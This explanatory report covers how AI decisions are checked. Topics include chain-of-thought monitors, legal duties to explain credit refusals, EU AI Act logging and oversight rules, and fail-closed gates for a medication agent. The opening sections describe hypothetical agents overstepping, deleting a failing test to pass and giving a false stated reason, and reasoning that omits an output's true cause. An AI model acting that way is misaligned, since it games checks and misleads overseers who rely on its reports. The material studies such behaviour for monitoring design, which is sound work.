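Developers may be able to reverse some of the loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its output. This improved monitoring in all three experimental models whose reasoning had become less informative. But reasoning can predict an output well and still omit its cause. In the triangle example, a chain of thought that ends in "32 cm" predicts the answer perfectly, even if it leaves out what led the model to that answer.

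### Reading the reasoning or judging the actions

These results strengthen the case for judging actions alone. Actions cause the harm, and the software that carries them out can record them without relying on the model's description. An agent's account can also mislead the reviewer, which is why Claude Code's auto mode removes the agent's prose. A check on actions also remains just as effective if chains of thought become less informative.

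Whether an action is acceptable can depend on why the agent took it. Suppose a developer asks an agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent deletes a test that keeps failing. The agent may have deleted it because it was obsolete, or only because it was failing. The tool call is identical in both cases, and the chain of thought may contain the only evidence of the agent's reason.

Experiments differ on how much a monitor gains from seeing a model's reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, reports that monitors with access to the reasoning outperformed monitors that saw only actions. Gema and colleagues found a much smaller benefit. They measured how often monitors rated a tailored answer above an untailored one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A recent OpenAI model, used as a monitor with access to the reasoning, scored 0.71 to 0.73.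 The reasoning added 0.01 to 0.02 to its score for cues in the user's message and no detectable amount for cues from tools. A weaker monitor gained slightly more, 0.020 to 0.027, in every condition. The tasks may explain part of the difference between the two studies, since the slant in a tailored answer is visible in the answer itself, so the reasoning has less to add.

A monitor can combine the two kinds of evidence if it treats disclosure and silence differently. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent oversteps in 1% of runs, and that its reasoning shows signs of overstepping in 60% of those runs and in 0.5% of the runs where it stays within bounds. When the signs appear, the probability that the agent overstepped rises from 1% to about 55%, which is ample reason for a person to review the run. When they don't appear, it falls only to 0.4%. If the agent's reasoning became less complete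 and showed signs in only 20% of the runs where it overstepped, their absence would lower the probability only to 0.8%.

A model's reasoning is therefore much more useful for raising suspicion than for removing it. A monitor can safely add an alert when the reasoning looks suspicious, but it should not cancel an alert triggered by the model's actions just because the reasoning looks innocent.

### Checking a stated reason against records

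A stated reason becomes more useful when it refers to something that the model did not write. For the deleted test, a reviewer might find these:

| Stated reason | Record to check | What a match supports | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asked for old tests to go | The user's messages | The user authorised some deletions | Whether the request covered this test |
| The function it tests no longer exists | The code just before the deletion | The test was obsolete | Whether the agent deleted it for that reason |
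| All the other tests passed | Tool calls and their outputs | The agent ran them, with that result | Whether they cover the same behaviour |
| The agent believed nobody needed it | None | Nothing | Whether the agent had any grounds |

The record has to predate the action. If the agent searched for the function only after deleting the test, the search may show that the deletion did no harm, but it can't have been the reason for the deletion.

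When a model's stated reason matches the facts, this supports the justification for the action but doesn't establish the model's motive. For example, deleting a test is defensible if the function it tested no longer exists, even if the model would have deleted the test anyway. For many purposes, a justification is enough, and the stated reasoning need not be faithful to what caused the action. The actual cause does matter in some cases, such as when the law entitles someone to the real reasons for a decision. Similarly, Barez and colleagues consider reasoning that omits a shortcut useful once someone has validated it, but they consider reasoning that rationalises a hinted answer actively misleading.

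A mismatch between the agent's stated reason and the trace can be more conclusive than a match. If the agent wrote that all the other tests had passed, but a complete trace contains no test run, the statement is false regardless of what went on inside the model. A monitor can detect this before the deletion takes effect by looking for the test run in the trace, without judging whether the agent's reasoning sounds sincere.

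## Credit refusals: reasons owed to the applicant

When a lender refuses someone credit, United States and European Union law entitles the applicant to the real reasons, not merely plausible ones. A credit-scoring model usually produces only a number, so the lender has to work out the reasons from how the model reached it.

Nobody can check the reasons for a credit refusal in advance, because they don't exist until the lender decides. Before deployment, a lender can test its scoring model, and the program that selects reasons, on past applicants. But the reasons for each refusal depend on the applicant's whole record. Heavy credit card use may be the main reason for refusing one person but a minor reason for refusing another who has also missed several payments.

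### The duty in the United States

The American duty comes from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Regulation B puts into practice. A lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant the outcome. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action* quotes the regulation's two examples of insufficient reasons: that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, and that the refusal followed the lender's internal standards.

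The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees the regulation, publishes an official commentary on it. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. The lender must name a factor, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan, but need not explain how or why it counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

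The CFPB issued two circulars on how this duty applies to algorithms. In 2022, it stated that lenders owe accurate reasons however complex their models are. In 2023, it warned that lenders often could not rely on the checklist of reasons in the regulation's sample forms, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) reports. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but no longer relies on the circulars.

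Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the withdrawal left the act and the official commentary unchanged. Lenders that use machine learning have lost the bureau's guidance on their particular case, but they still have to give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit.

### One scorecard, two main reasons

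Suppose a lender gives points for three factors and approves anyone with at least 70 points. One factor is the number of "inquiries" (other lenders' recent checks of the applicant's credit file), and fewer inquiries earn more points.

| Factor | Applicant | Maximum | Average | Below maximum | Below average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit use | 10 | 60 | 40 | 50 | 30 |
| Length of history | 15 | 80 | 25 | 65 | 10 |
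| Recent inquiries | 20 | 30 | 28 | 10 | 8 |
| Total | 45 | 170 | 93 | 125 | 48 |

The applicant has 45 points, so the lender refuses. The main reason is length of history if the applicant's points are compared with the maximum (65 points short), but credit use if they are compared with the average (30 points short).

The comparison with the maximum is a poor guide because it favours whichever factor carries the most points. Even an average applicant is 55 points below the maximum for history, so history would be listed first for most people.

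Rescoring the application shows which factor could have changed the outcome. If credit use rises to the average of 40, the total becomes 75 and the lender approves. The total is only 55 if history rises to its average instead, and 53 if inquiries are average.

The official commentary describes two acceptable comparisons, one with the average for all applicants and one with the average for those who reached the passing score or slightly exceeded it. Any other method that produces substantially similar results is also acceptable. The averages in the table add up to 93, which is too far above the cutoff for people who only just passed, so they must be for all applicants.

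The two permitted comparisons can also give different results. If the people who only just passed averaged 18 for credit use, 28 for history and 26 for inquiries, or 72 in total, the applicant is 8, 13 and 6 points short, and history is again the main reason. Two lenders with identical scorecards could therefore give this applicant different main reasons while both following the commentary.

### Shapley values and counterfactual explanations

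A scorecard adds points for each factor independently, but in a machine-learned model the effect of one factor can depend on the others, so the shortfall on each factor can't be read off directly. Shapley values allow such models to be explained by comparison with a reference applicant, such as one with average values. The calculation replaces the reference applicant's values one at a time with those of the refused applicant and records how much the score worsens after each replacement. The result can depend on the order of replacement, so the method averages over all possible orders.

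For *n* factors, let *v*(*S*) be the total number of points lost when the factors in the set *S* have the applicant's values and the others keep the reference values. The Shapley value of factor *j* is

φ(*j*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *j*. The values always add up to the whole gap between the applicant and the reference. On the scorecard, the order makes no difference, so the Shapley values are simply the shortfalls: 30, 10 and 8 against the average, or 50, 65 and 10 against the maximum. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed this method for refusal notices in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), and the bank later applied for a patent.

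A counterfactual explanation extends the rescoring test. It describes a change to the applicant's record that would have reversed the decision, usually the smallest one. With *x* for the actual record, *x*′ for the changed one and *d* for the distance between them, the task is to

minimise *d*(*x*, *x*′) subject to score(*x*′) ≥ 70

The applicant on the scorecard needs 25 more points. Raising the points for credit use from 10 to 35 would be enough, and so would raising the points for history from 15 to 40. Inquiries alone can't close the gap, because they can add only 10 more points. The choice of *d* determines which change counts as "smallest". Paying down a card may take months, while building a longer credit history may take years.

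The two methods can rank reasons differently even with the same reference applicant. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short history and high credit use add 4 units to the estimated risk, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 units on their own, and inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley value | Risk removed by correcting this factor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
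| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |

A notice that lists the two largest Shapley values includes late payments and inquiries but not credit use. If the credit-use figure in the applicant's file is wrong, the applicant gets no prompt to check it, although correcting it would help the most.

Changing one factor at a time has the opposite weakness. Suppose a model adds a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and an applicant has both. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither appears to affect the score. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that American law does not settle how to treat such combined effects, and that a lender has to justify its choice.

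### How often the reasons differ

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six explanation methods on four datasets, one of which contained 1,000 German loan applicants. The methods often gave different top factors or ranked them differently. Of 25 data scientists interviewed, 21 had often encountered such disagreements in their work. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, participants either resolved the disagreements arbitrarily, such as by picking a favourite method, or had no way to resolve them.

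Much of the disagreement between explanation methods can be about how they rank factors. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a credit-risk study, compared two popular methods, SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the original model's behaviour around one case. Across the whole dataset, the methods shared eight of their ten most important factors, but LIME's top factor ranked only eleventh for SHAP. Closely related methods agree more. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) compared two ways of dividing combined effects between factors and found that they ranked the factors differently in 17 of 138 cases.

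A lender can get different reasons for the same refusal by changing the comparison group, even if it keeps the same method. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit records in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* and calculated Shapley values for refused applicants. They compared each applicant first with a random sample of people who had only just passed, then with the people in that group whom the model treated most similarly to the applicant. The main reason changed for 32% of the refusals. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula changed it for only about 7%.

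One of Sudjianto and Burakov's applicants was using 53% of the available credit and had an account more than 90 days overdue. Late payment was the main reason when the applicant was compared with the random sample, which also used 53% on average but in which only about half had paid late. Credit use became the main reason when the comparison was with the more similar group, because everyone in it had paid late and they used only 27% of their credit on average. The researchers picked this case because the change was unusually large. The 32% comes from simulated data, so the rate at a real lender could be quite different.

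### What European law requires

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer, called CK in the court papers, asked how the assessment worked. Dun & Bradstreet replied that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and it disclosed a score that suggested very good credit.

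The case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) on the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. It held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. They must be able to understand which of their data the company used, and how. A formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

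The court suggested it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The scorecard applicant could learn, for example, that 25 more points for credit use would have led to approval. Giving only "credit use" as the reason could satisfy Regulation B but would probably fail the European test, because it leaves out how the lender used the information.

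CK also wanted to check the explanation. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she would need the formula and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, calculated under the same rule. The CJEU did not give her a direct right to all of this. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. A country may not adopt a general rule denying access to trade secrets.

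The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions* summarises a 2023 case about the German company SCHUFA, in which the CJEU held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. But a loan officer may give the score less weight than that.

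The EU AI Act extends the right to explanation to decisions in which a person plays a larger part. Its *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) covers decisions that are based on a high-risk system's output and significantly affect someone in a way that person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system, here the lender, must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

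Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 and seems to have kept that date. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the AI Act, postponed only some obligations, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. But DLA Piper reports that the rules for high-risk systems of this kind now start on 2 December 2027, so a lender might argue that applicants cannot use Article 86 until then.

### A check for each notice

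In January 2025, the CFPB told lenders to test and validate their reasons rigorously, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Highlights Fair Lending Risks in Advanced Credit Scoring Models* (2025) reports. A lender could run such a test on every notice before sending it:

1. Score the stored application again with the same version of the model and confirm the refusal.
2. Recalculate the reasons with the lender's chosen method and comparison group. Confirm that the model really scored every factor in the notice and that no principal reason is missing.
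3. Change each factor in the notice on its own, within what is possible for this applicant, and record whether the lender would then approve.

If the notice fails either of the first two steps, the lender should hold it back, correct it and send it within the 30-day deadline, which still applies. Failing the third step needs a different response, because a principal reason can be genuine even if changing it alone would not have led to approval.

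*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) expresses the third step as a number, the share of possible changes to a factor that would lead to approval. In its example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor applies for credit. The model would approve this person with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval, so it scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it.

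They applied this measure to notices with up to four reasons, using a simple model trained on US home-equity credit data. The notices contained no factor that could reverse the refusal on its own in 77.3% of cases with SHAP and 92.7% with LIME. The methods account for only part of this, because only 41.0% of the refused applicants had such a factor. Another 36.8% needed to change at least two factors, and 22.2% could not get approval through any change the researchers considered possible. Among the applicants who could reverse the refusal by changing one factor, SHAP found such a factor for about 55% and LIME for about 18%.

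Cheon and colleagues propose listing only factors that can reverse the refusal, and giving no explanation to people who cannot change the outcome. An American lender could not adopt this unchanged, because Regulation B requires it to disclose the principal reasons even if the applicant cannot change them. It could keep the principal reasons and add a sentence saying which of them, if any, would have been enough to reverse the refusal.

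All three steps use the lender's own data. If the credit file wrongly shows a maxed-out card, the notice will still pass, because the model did score that figure. Only someone who knows the true balance can spot the mistake, and one purpose of sending the applicant a reason is to let them do so.

### True reasons that are bad or unlawful

A refusal notice can accurately report a model's reason even when the model's behaviour makes no sense. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) describes a model that refused an applicant but would have accepted the same person for a slightly larger loan. Cheon and colleagues found an applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 who could get approval by changing income alone only if it fell by at least 581. "Monthly income" would pass every step of the check as a reason for this refusal, but an applicant given that reason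 would naturally try to earn more, and the lender would refuse again.

The true reason for a refusal can also be illegal. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race or sex. If a model lowers applicants' scores for being women, a notice that accurately gives "sex" as a reason is evidence that the lender broke the law. Shanklin and colleagues recount that Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. That works only if the notice is accurate, because a lender could otherwise hide an illegal reason behind a legal one.

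An accurate notice may still reveal nothing about discrimination. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction about the same case. In 76.8% of comparisons, the two models' three most important factors were not all the same. Sex could be in the top three for one model but not the other, so whether a notice raises suspicion may depend on which model the lender chose.

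A model can also disadvantage a group through factors that look neutral. According to Orrick (2025), CFPB examiners found worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white applicants at credit card lenders that used machine learning. The reason for each refusal may still have been accurate. A disparity between groups appears only when someone compares many decisions.

Regulation B used to include an "effects test", under which a neutral rule could be unlawful because of its unequal results. Shanklin and colleagues report that a 2026 rule removed this test but kept the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. So marking down short credit histories may no longer break Regulation B merely because it hurts one group more, but it still does if the lender chose that factor to exclude the group. In both cases, the lender could accurately give "length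 of credit history" as its reason for refusing credit.

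## The EU AI Act: duties that continue after a system is sold

To find disparities between groups, someone has to keep collecting a system's decisions after it goes into use. The EU AI Act (European Parliament and Council, 2024) divides this work between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. The heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, and most of those duties do not apply yet.

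### The purpose that the provider declares

Much depends on a system's intended purpose, which the European Commission's page *Article 3* defines as the use that the provider means the system for, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The provider specifies this use in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, so it cannot disown a use that its own advertisements promote. A user's request, which sets the purpose for a coding agent, cannot set the intended purpose under the Act.

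Suppose a software company sells a supermarket chain a tool that reads job applications, scores each from 0 to 100 and ranks the applicants by score. According to its instructions, the tool is meant for shop job applications written in German, and a recruiter decides whom to interview.

This description makes the tool high-risk, because the Act's Annex III lists systems intended to filter job applications and evaluate candidates. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, but never those that profile people, as this tool does. The description also determines what the provider has to test, since Article 3 defines performance as the ability to achieve the intended purpose. Good results on applications from engineers would therefore be weak evidence of the tool's performance. The instructions limit the chain to the same use, so it could not use the scores to choose which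 employees to dismiss.

High-risk status also allows market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that enforce the Act, to inspect the tool. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require assessment by an outside body before sale, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The provider of a hiring tool assesses its own product, which makes the evidence from actual use more important.

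### The ranking tool in use

| Duty | Who acts | On what evidence | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record events (Article 12) | Provider builds the logging | Events relevant to risks and monitoring | Authorities, on request |
| Keep the logs (Articles 19 and 26) | Whoever controls them | The logs themselves | Authorities, on request |
| Oversee the tool (Articles 14 and 26) | Provider designs for it, chain assigns people | Scores, applications, the tool's known limits | Nobody, unless a risk appears |
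| Monitor and suspend use (Article 26) | Chain | The tool's operation, judged by the instructions | Provider or distributor, and the authority |
| Monitor after sale (Article 72) | Provider | Data from deployers and other sources | Authorities, through the documentation |
| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider, or the chain if it cannot reach the provider | A likely causal link to the tool | The authority where the incident occurred |

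*Article 12* requires the tool to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and support monitoring by the provider and the chain. The article specifies what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, not for hiring tools. For biometric identification, the log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result.

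A log entry such as "14:02, applicant 311, score 47" would show that the tool ran. To find out why the score was 47, someone would also need the application as the tool received it and the model version. A lender needs the same two things to rescore a refused application.

The provider and the chain must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, sets a different period. The period must also suit the system's intended purpose, so six months may be too short for hiring. If the chain kept its logs for only six months, an applicant rejected in January who first suspected discrimination in September might find that the logs had been deleted.

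*Article 14* requires that the people overseeing the tool be able to understand its limits, spot anomalies, interpret a score, disregard or reverse it, and stop the tool. The provider can build some oversight measures into the tool, such as a screen that shows the application beside the score, and leave others to the chain, such as a second reading of some low-scoring applications. Under *Article 26*, the chain must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A recruiter who needs a manager's permission to move anyone up the list would lack that authority.

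Under Article 14, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness may not help much, given how readily the testers in Anthropic's study approved dangerous commands. The article sets no measure of success, such as the share of wrongly low scores that recruiters should catch.

The chain must follow the instructions, monitor the tool and, if it controls the input, make sure the applications suit the intended purpose. It must also suspend the tool if it has reason to think that even correct use may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. For example, recruiters might notice that applicants with an employment gap always score below 30, and that most of them are women returning from parental leave. This could be unlawful discrimination, and the chain would have to suspend the tool without waiting for proof.

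The chain also has to tell applicants that it uses the tool. Rejected applicants may have a right to an explanation under Article 86.

One employer may have too few applicants to notice such a pattern, but the provider can combine data from many employers. *Article 72* requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the tool's performance throughout its lifetime and to evaluate whether it still meets the Act's requirements. One reason is that some systems continue to learn after sale, according to the European Commission's *Recital 155*. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the tool interacts with other AI systems, which could include the chatbots applicants use to write their applications.

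But the provider may not get all the data it needs. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, and Article 26 requires them to inform the provider only "where relevant". A provider that wants logs from every deployer would probably have to require them in the sales contract.

Comparing ethnic groups also requires data on applicants' ethnicity, which EU law protects especially strictly. The omnibus allows deployers as well as providers to process such data to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including artificial data, would not be enough, and they must delete the ethnicity data afterwards. The new permission for deployers does not oblige them to look for bias.

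### Reporting a serious incident

A serious incident need not involve physical injury. Article 3 also includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a tool that unlawfully marks down women could cause one. *Article 73* sets these deadlines, which run from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |
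| A death | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" | 2 days |

The provider would have 15 days to report discrimination at one German supermarket chain. If the same fault also harmed applicants in France and Spain, it could count as a widespread infringement, and the provider would have two days.

The report then passes through several hands:

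1. The chain identifies the incident and immediately informs the provider, followed by any importer or distributor and the authorities.
2. The provider reports to the authority as soon as it finds a causal link with the tool, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It can send an incomplete report first to meet the deadline.
3. The provider investigates, assesses the risk and takes corrective action.
4. The authority informs the public bodies that protect fundamental rights. It must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report, and it must notify the Commission immediately.

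During the investigation, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the tool in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Otherwise, an engineer who retrained the model to see whether the bias disappeared might destroy evidence of its cause.

It is harder to say when the reporting period starts. Unlike a death, discrimination may emerge gradually from statistics, and a court may take years to confirm it. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act's threshold for a "serious" incident as vague. The Commission was supposed to issue guidance by 2 August 2025 but opened a consultation on a draft that September, as the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) records. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) includes the aim of warning authorities early about potentially harmful patterns, which would make little sense if providers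 could wait for a court ruling before reporting.

### An employer that becomes the provider

Now suppose the chain never bought a hiring tool, but already pays for a general text summariser that its provider sells for reports and emails. The head of recruitment writes a standard instruction for all 200 shops, telling the summariser to summarise job applications and put the strongest first, so it is now ranking the applications.

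Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk counts as its provider. The chain would then have to document and assess the summariser as a hiring tool, monitor it after introducing it and report serious incidents, even though it did not train the model and may not be able to inspect it.

The company that made the summariser would no longer be the provider of the chain's version, but it would have to help the chain. The omnibus specifies that this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. Companies that refuse can be fined.

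However, the original provider owes no such help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* that some providers were already excluding high-risk uses in their policies. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the chain with a provider's duties but without the original provider's help. Another paragraph of Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. That paragraph has no such exception, but a supplier that has forbidden the use is unlikely to sign.

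Article 25 does not specify how far a new use must go before it changes the purpose. If one recruiter pastes two applications into the summariser one afternoon, this may only be "reasonably foreseeable misuse", the Act's term for predictable use outside the intended purpose. A standing instruction to do this across 200 shops looks much more like a change of purpose. A monitor that reads one request could not distinguish the two cases, because they differ in what the chain has decided and how often it uses the summariser this way.

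### Models without a single purpose

The Act follows the usual pattern of product safety law, in which the maker names a use and shows that the product is safe for it. Bertuzzi observes that this pattern fits general-purpose AI poorly. Article 3 defines a general-purpose model by its ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and no provider can test all of them or write instructions for each. If the law treated every possible use as intended, almost every such model would be high-risk, but if it considered only the uses that the provider named, nobody would be responsible for the others.

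The Act therefore regulates the model separately from the systems that people build with it. Providers of general-purpose models have had their own duties since 2 August 2025, whatever the models are used for. They have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which depends on its capabilities and reach. The high-risk duties begin when somebody gives a system based on the model a high-risk purpose. The organisation that knows the purpose therefore has these duties, although it may know the least about the model.

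Supervision is also divided between the Commission and national authorities. If one company develops both the summariser and its underlying model, the omnibus generally puts the Commission's AI Office in charge of supervising the summariser. The national authority would normally still supervise the chain's hiring version, because the chain did not develop the model.

AI agents fit this scheme less easily, because an agent can take on a high-risk task in the middle of ordinary work. If a manager at a chain of shops asks an office assistant to "sort out the applications for the Cologne shop", it may rank the applicants and reject some of them, although nobody at the chain decided to use it for hiring. The European Commission states in its answers to common questions about the Act that agents are not a separate category and that the definitions of systems and models cover them, though it calls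 its thinking preliminary.

### What applies in December 2026

The omnibus appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports. It changed these dates:

| Rules | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 12, 14, 19, 25 and 26, for uses in Annex III such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
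| The same articles, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Articles 72 and 73 | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's template for monitoring plans | 2 February 2026 | 2 September 2027 |

The duties of post-market monitoring and incident reporting have therefore formally applied since August 2026. But they fall on providers of high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not yet apply to hiring tools.

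Article 111 of the amended Act also suggests that these duties have little practical effect yet. It covers high-risk systems that reach the market before the high-risk rules start. Except for its outright bans, the Act applies to these systems only if their design changes significantly after that date. A company that sells a ranking tool today can therefore argue that it does not yet have to monitor the tool or report incidents. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, likewise gives December 2027 as the start date for the obligations on Annex III systems.

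Under the exemption, a provider that lawfully sells one copy of the tool before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same model for years without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. A provider that wants to keep the exemption has a reason to avoid major changes, even ones that would make the tool fairer.

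For now, the supermarket chain's use of the tool falls mainly under data protection and equality law, but a few parts of the AI Act already apply. The Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and requires employers that use AI to help their staff understand it.

### What a check would have to detect

A common criticism is that the Act requires logs and oversight without specifying what to look for. Article 14 refers to "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance" but does not define these for any kind of system. *Record-keeping*, an online guide to the Act's technical side, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record.

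Suppose 400 women and 600 men apply to the chain in one month, and the tool puts 20 women and 60 men at the top of its lists, or 5% of the women and 10% of the men. A monitor could calculate both rates every day and raise an alert if the rate for women fell too far below the rate for men. Articles 12, 14, 26 and 72 do not require this calculation or set a ratio at which someone must act. The tool could log every score correctly, and a recruiter could look at every list, without anyone comparing the two rates. A provider that never compared them might struggle to show that its monitoring was adequate, but it would have to show this only if an authority asked.

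Defenders of the Act reply that technical standards supply the detail. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre says standards define how to meet the Act's requirements in practice. The Commission has asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards on subjects including logging and human oversight. If a provider follows a standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers. It also makes sense to keep such detail out of the Act, because a hiring tool and a border-control system fail in different ways.

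So far, though, this reply depends mostly on draft standards. EN 18286, a standard on quality management, took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité already lists it as published but still lists the standards for logging, transparency and human oversight as under development. CEN and CENELEC sent the logging draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), to their members for comment in May. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes how the draft will work alongside an international standard on AI logging. Neither standard was final in June.

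To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the formal vote on a standard if the consultation has a positive outcome, and to deal with any comments in the next version. If the logging standard takes this route, an objection that it does not specify what to detect may come too late for the first edition. According to the law firm CMS, several members of the technical committee warned that the faster procedure could undermine consensus.

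A finished logging standard can define which events to record and in what form, but it may still not settle whether the supermarket's rates of 5% and 10% are acceptable, because that depends on the jobs, the applicants and equality law. The provider could answer that question in its post-market monitoring plan, which Article 72 makes part of the technical documentation. The Commission's template for these plans is voluntary and is due only three months before the high-risk rules start for hiring tools, but a provider could already write a rule into its plan, such as "calculate both rates every week, and investigate if the women's rate is below four-fifths of the men's". A monitor could apply that rule, and an authority could check whether the provider had followed it.

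## Records, review and compensation: who answers when a check fails

A weekly comparison of hiring rates can reveal a fault in thousands of decisions, but someone harmed by one of them has to establish what the system did in their case and then find someone to compensate them.

Suppose a hospital uses an agent, supplied by a software company, to prepare medication orders. At 09:00 the agent reads version 7 of a patient's medication list. At 09:20 a doctor starts the patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, and the hospital's database saves the updated list as version 8. At 09:40 the agent, still relying on version 7, orders ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding when taken with warfarin. The patient bleeds, and the hospital and the company blame each other.

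### Every gate must pass

Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, uses a medication order prepared from an outdated list to explain the Runtime Assurance Contract. Despite its name, this is a formal policy and not a legal agreement. It determines what an agent may do next from the evidence available at that moment. Zabolotnii calls its mandatory checks gates. Applied to the ibuprofen order, they might give these results:

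| Gate | What it requires | The order at 09:40 |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds | The policy allows the action, or a reviewer has approved it | Passes, because painkillers need no review here |
| Context | The information is fresh and traceable | Fails, because version 8 exists |
| Evidence | The record of the step is complete and its source valid | Passes |
| Eligibility | This version of the component may do this task | Passes |
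| Supervision | A qualified reviewer can respond in time | Does not apply |
| Resolution | No earlier failure remains open | Passes |

Each gate returns 1 for a pass, 0 for a failure and ⊥ if the result is unknown. The agent may act only if

(next step = act) ∧ (*g* = 1 for every applicable gate *g*)

which makes the contract fail-closed. A gate counts as "not applicable" only if the policy records why. Here the context gate fails, and the agent has to read the list again and prepare a new order from version 8. It has a limited number of retries, after which the order must go to a person, wait or stop. A language model's verdict that the order looks safe can't replace any of the gates.

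Some systems instead add up risk signals and refuse an action only when the total is too high:

act ⇔ Σ *w*ᵢ *m*ᵢ < τ

Here *m*ᵢ is the strength of a signal, *w*ᵢ its weight and τ the threshold for refusal. Zabolotnii took weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6 from an introductory example in one vendor's documentation. If "outdated list" had the largest weight and nothing else were wrong, the ibuprofen order would score 0.45 and go ahead.

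### The two rules on the same cases

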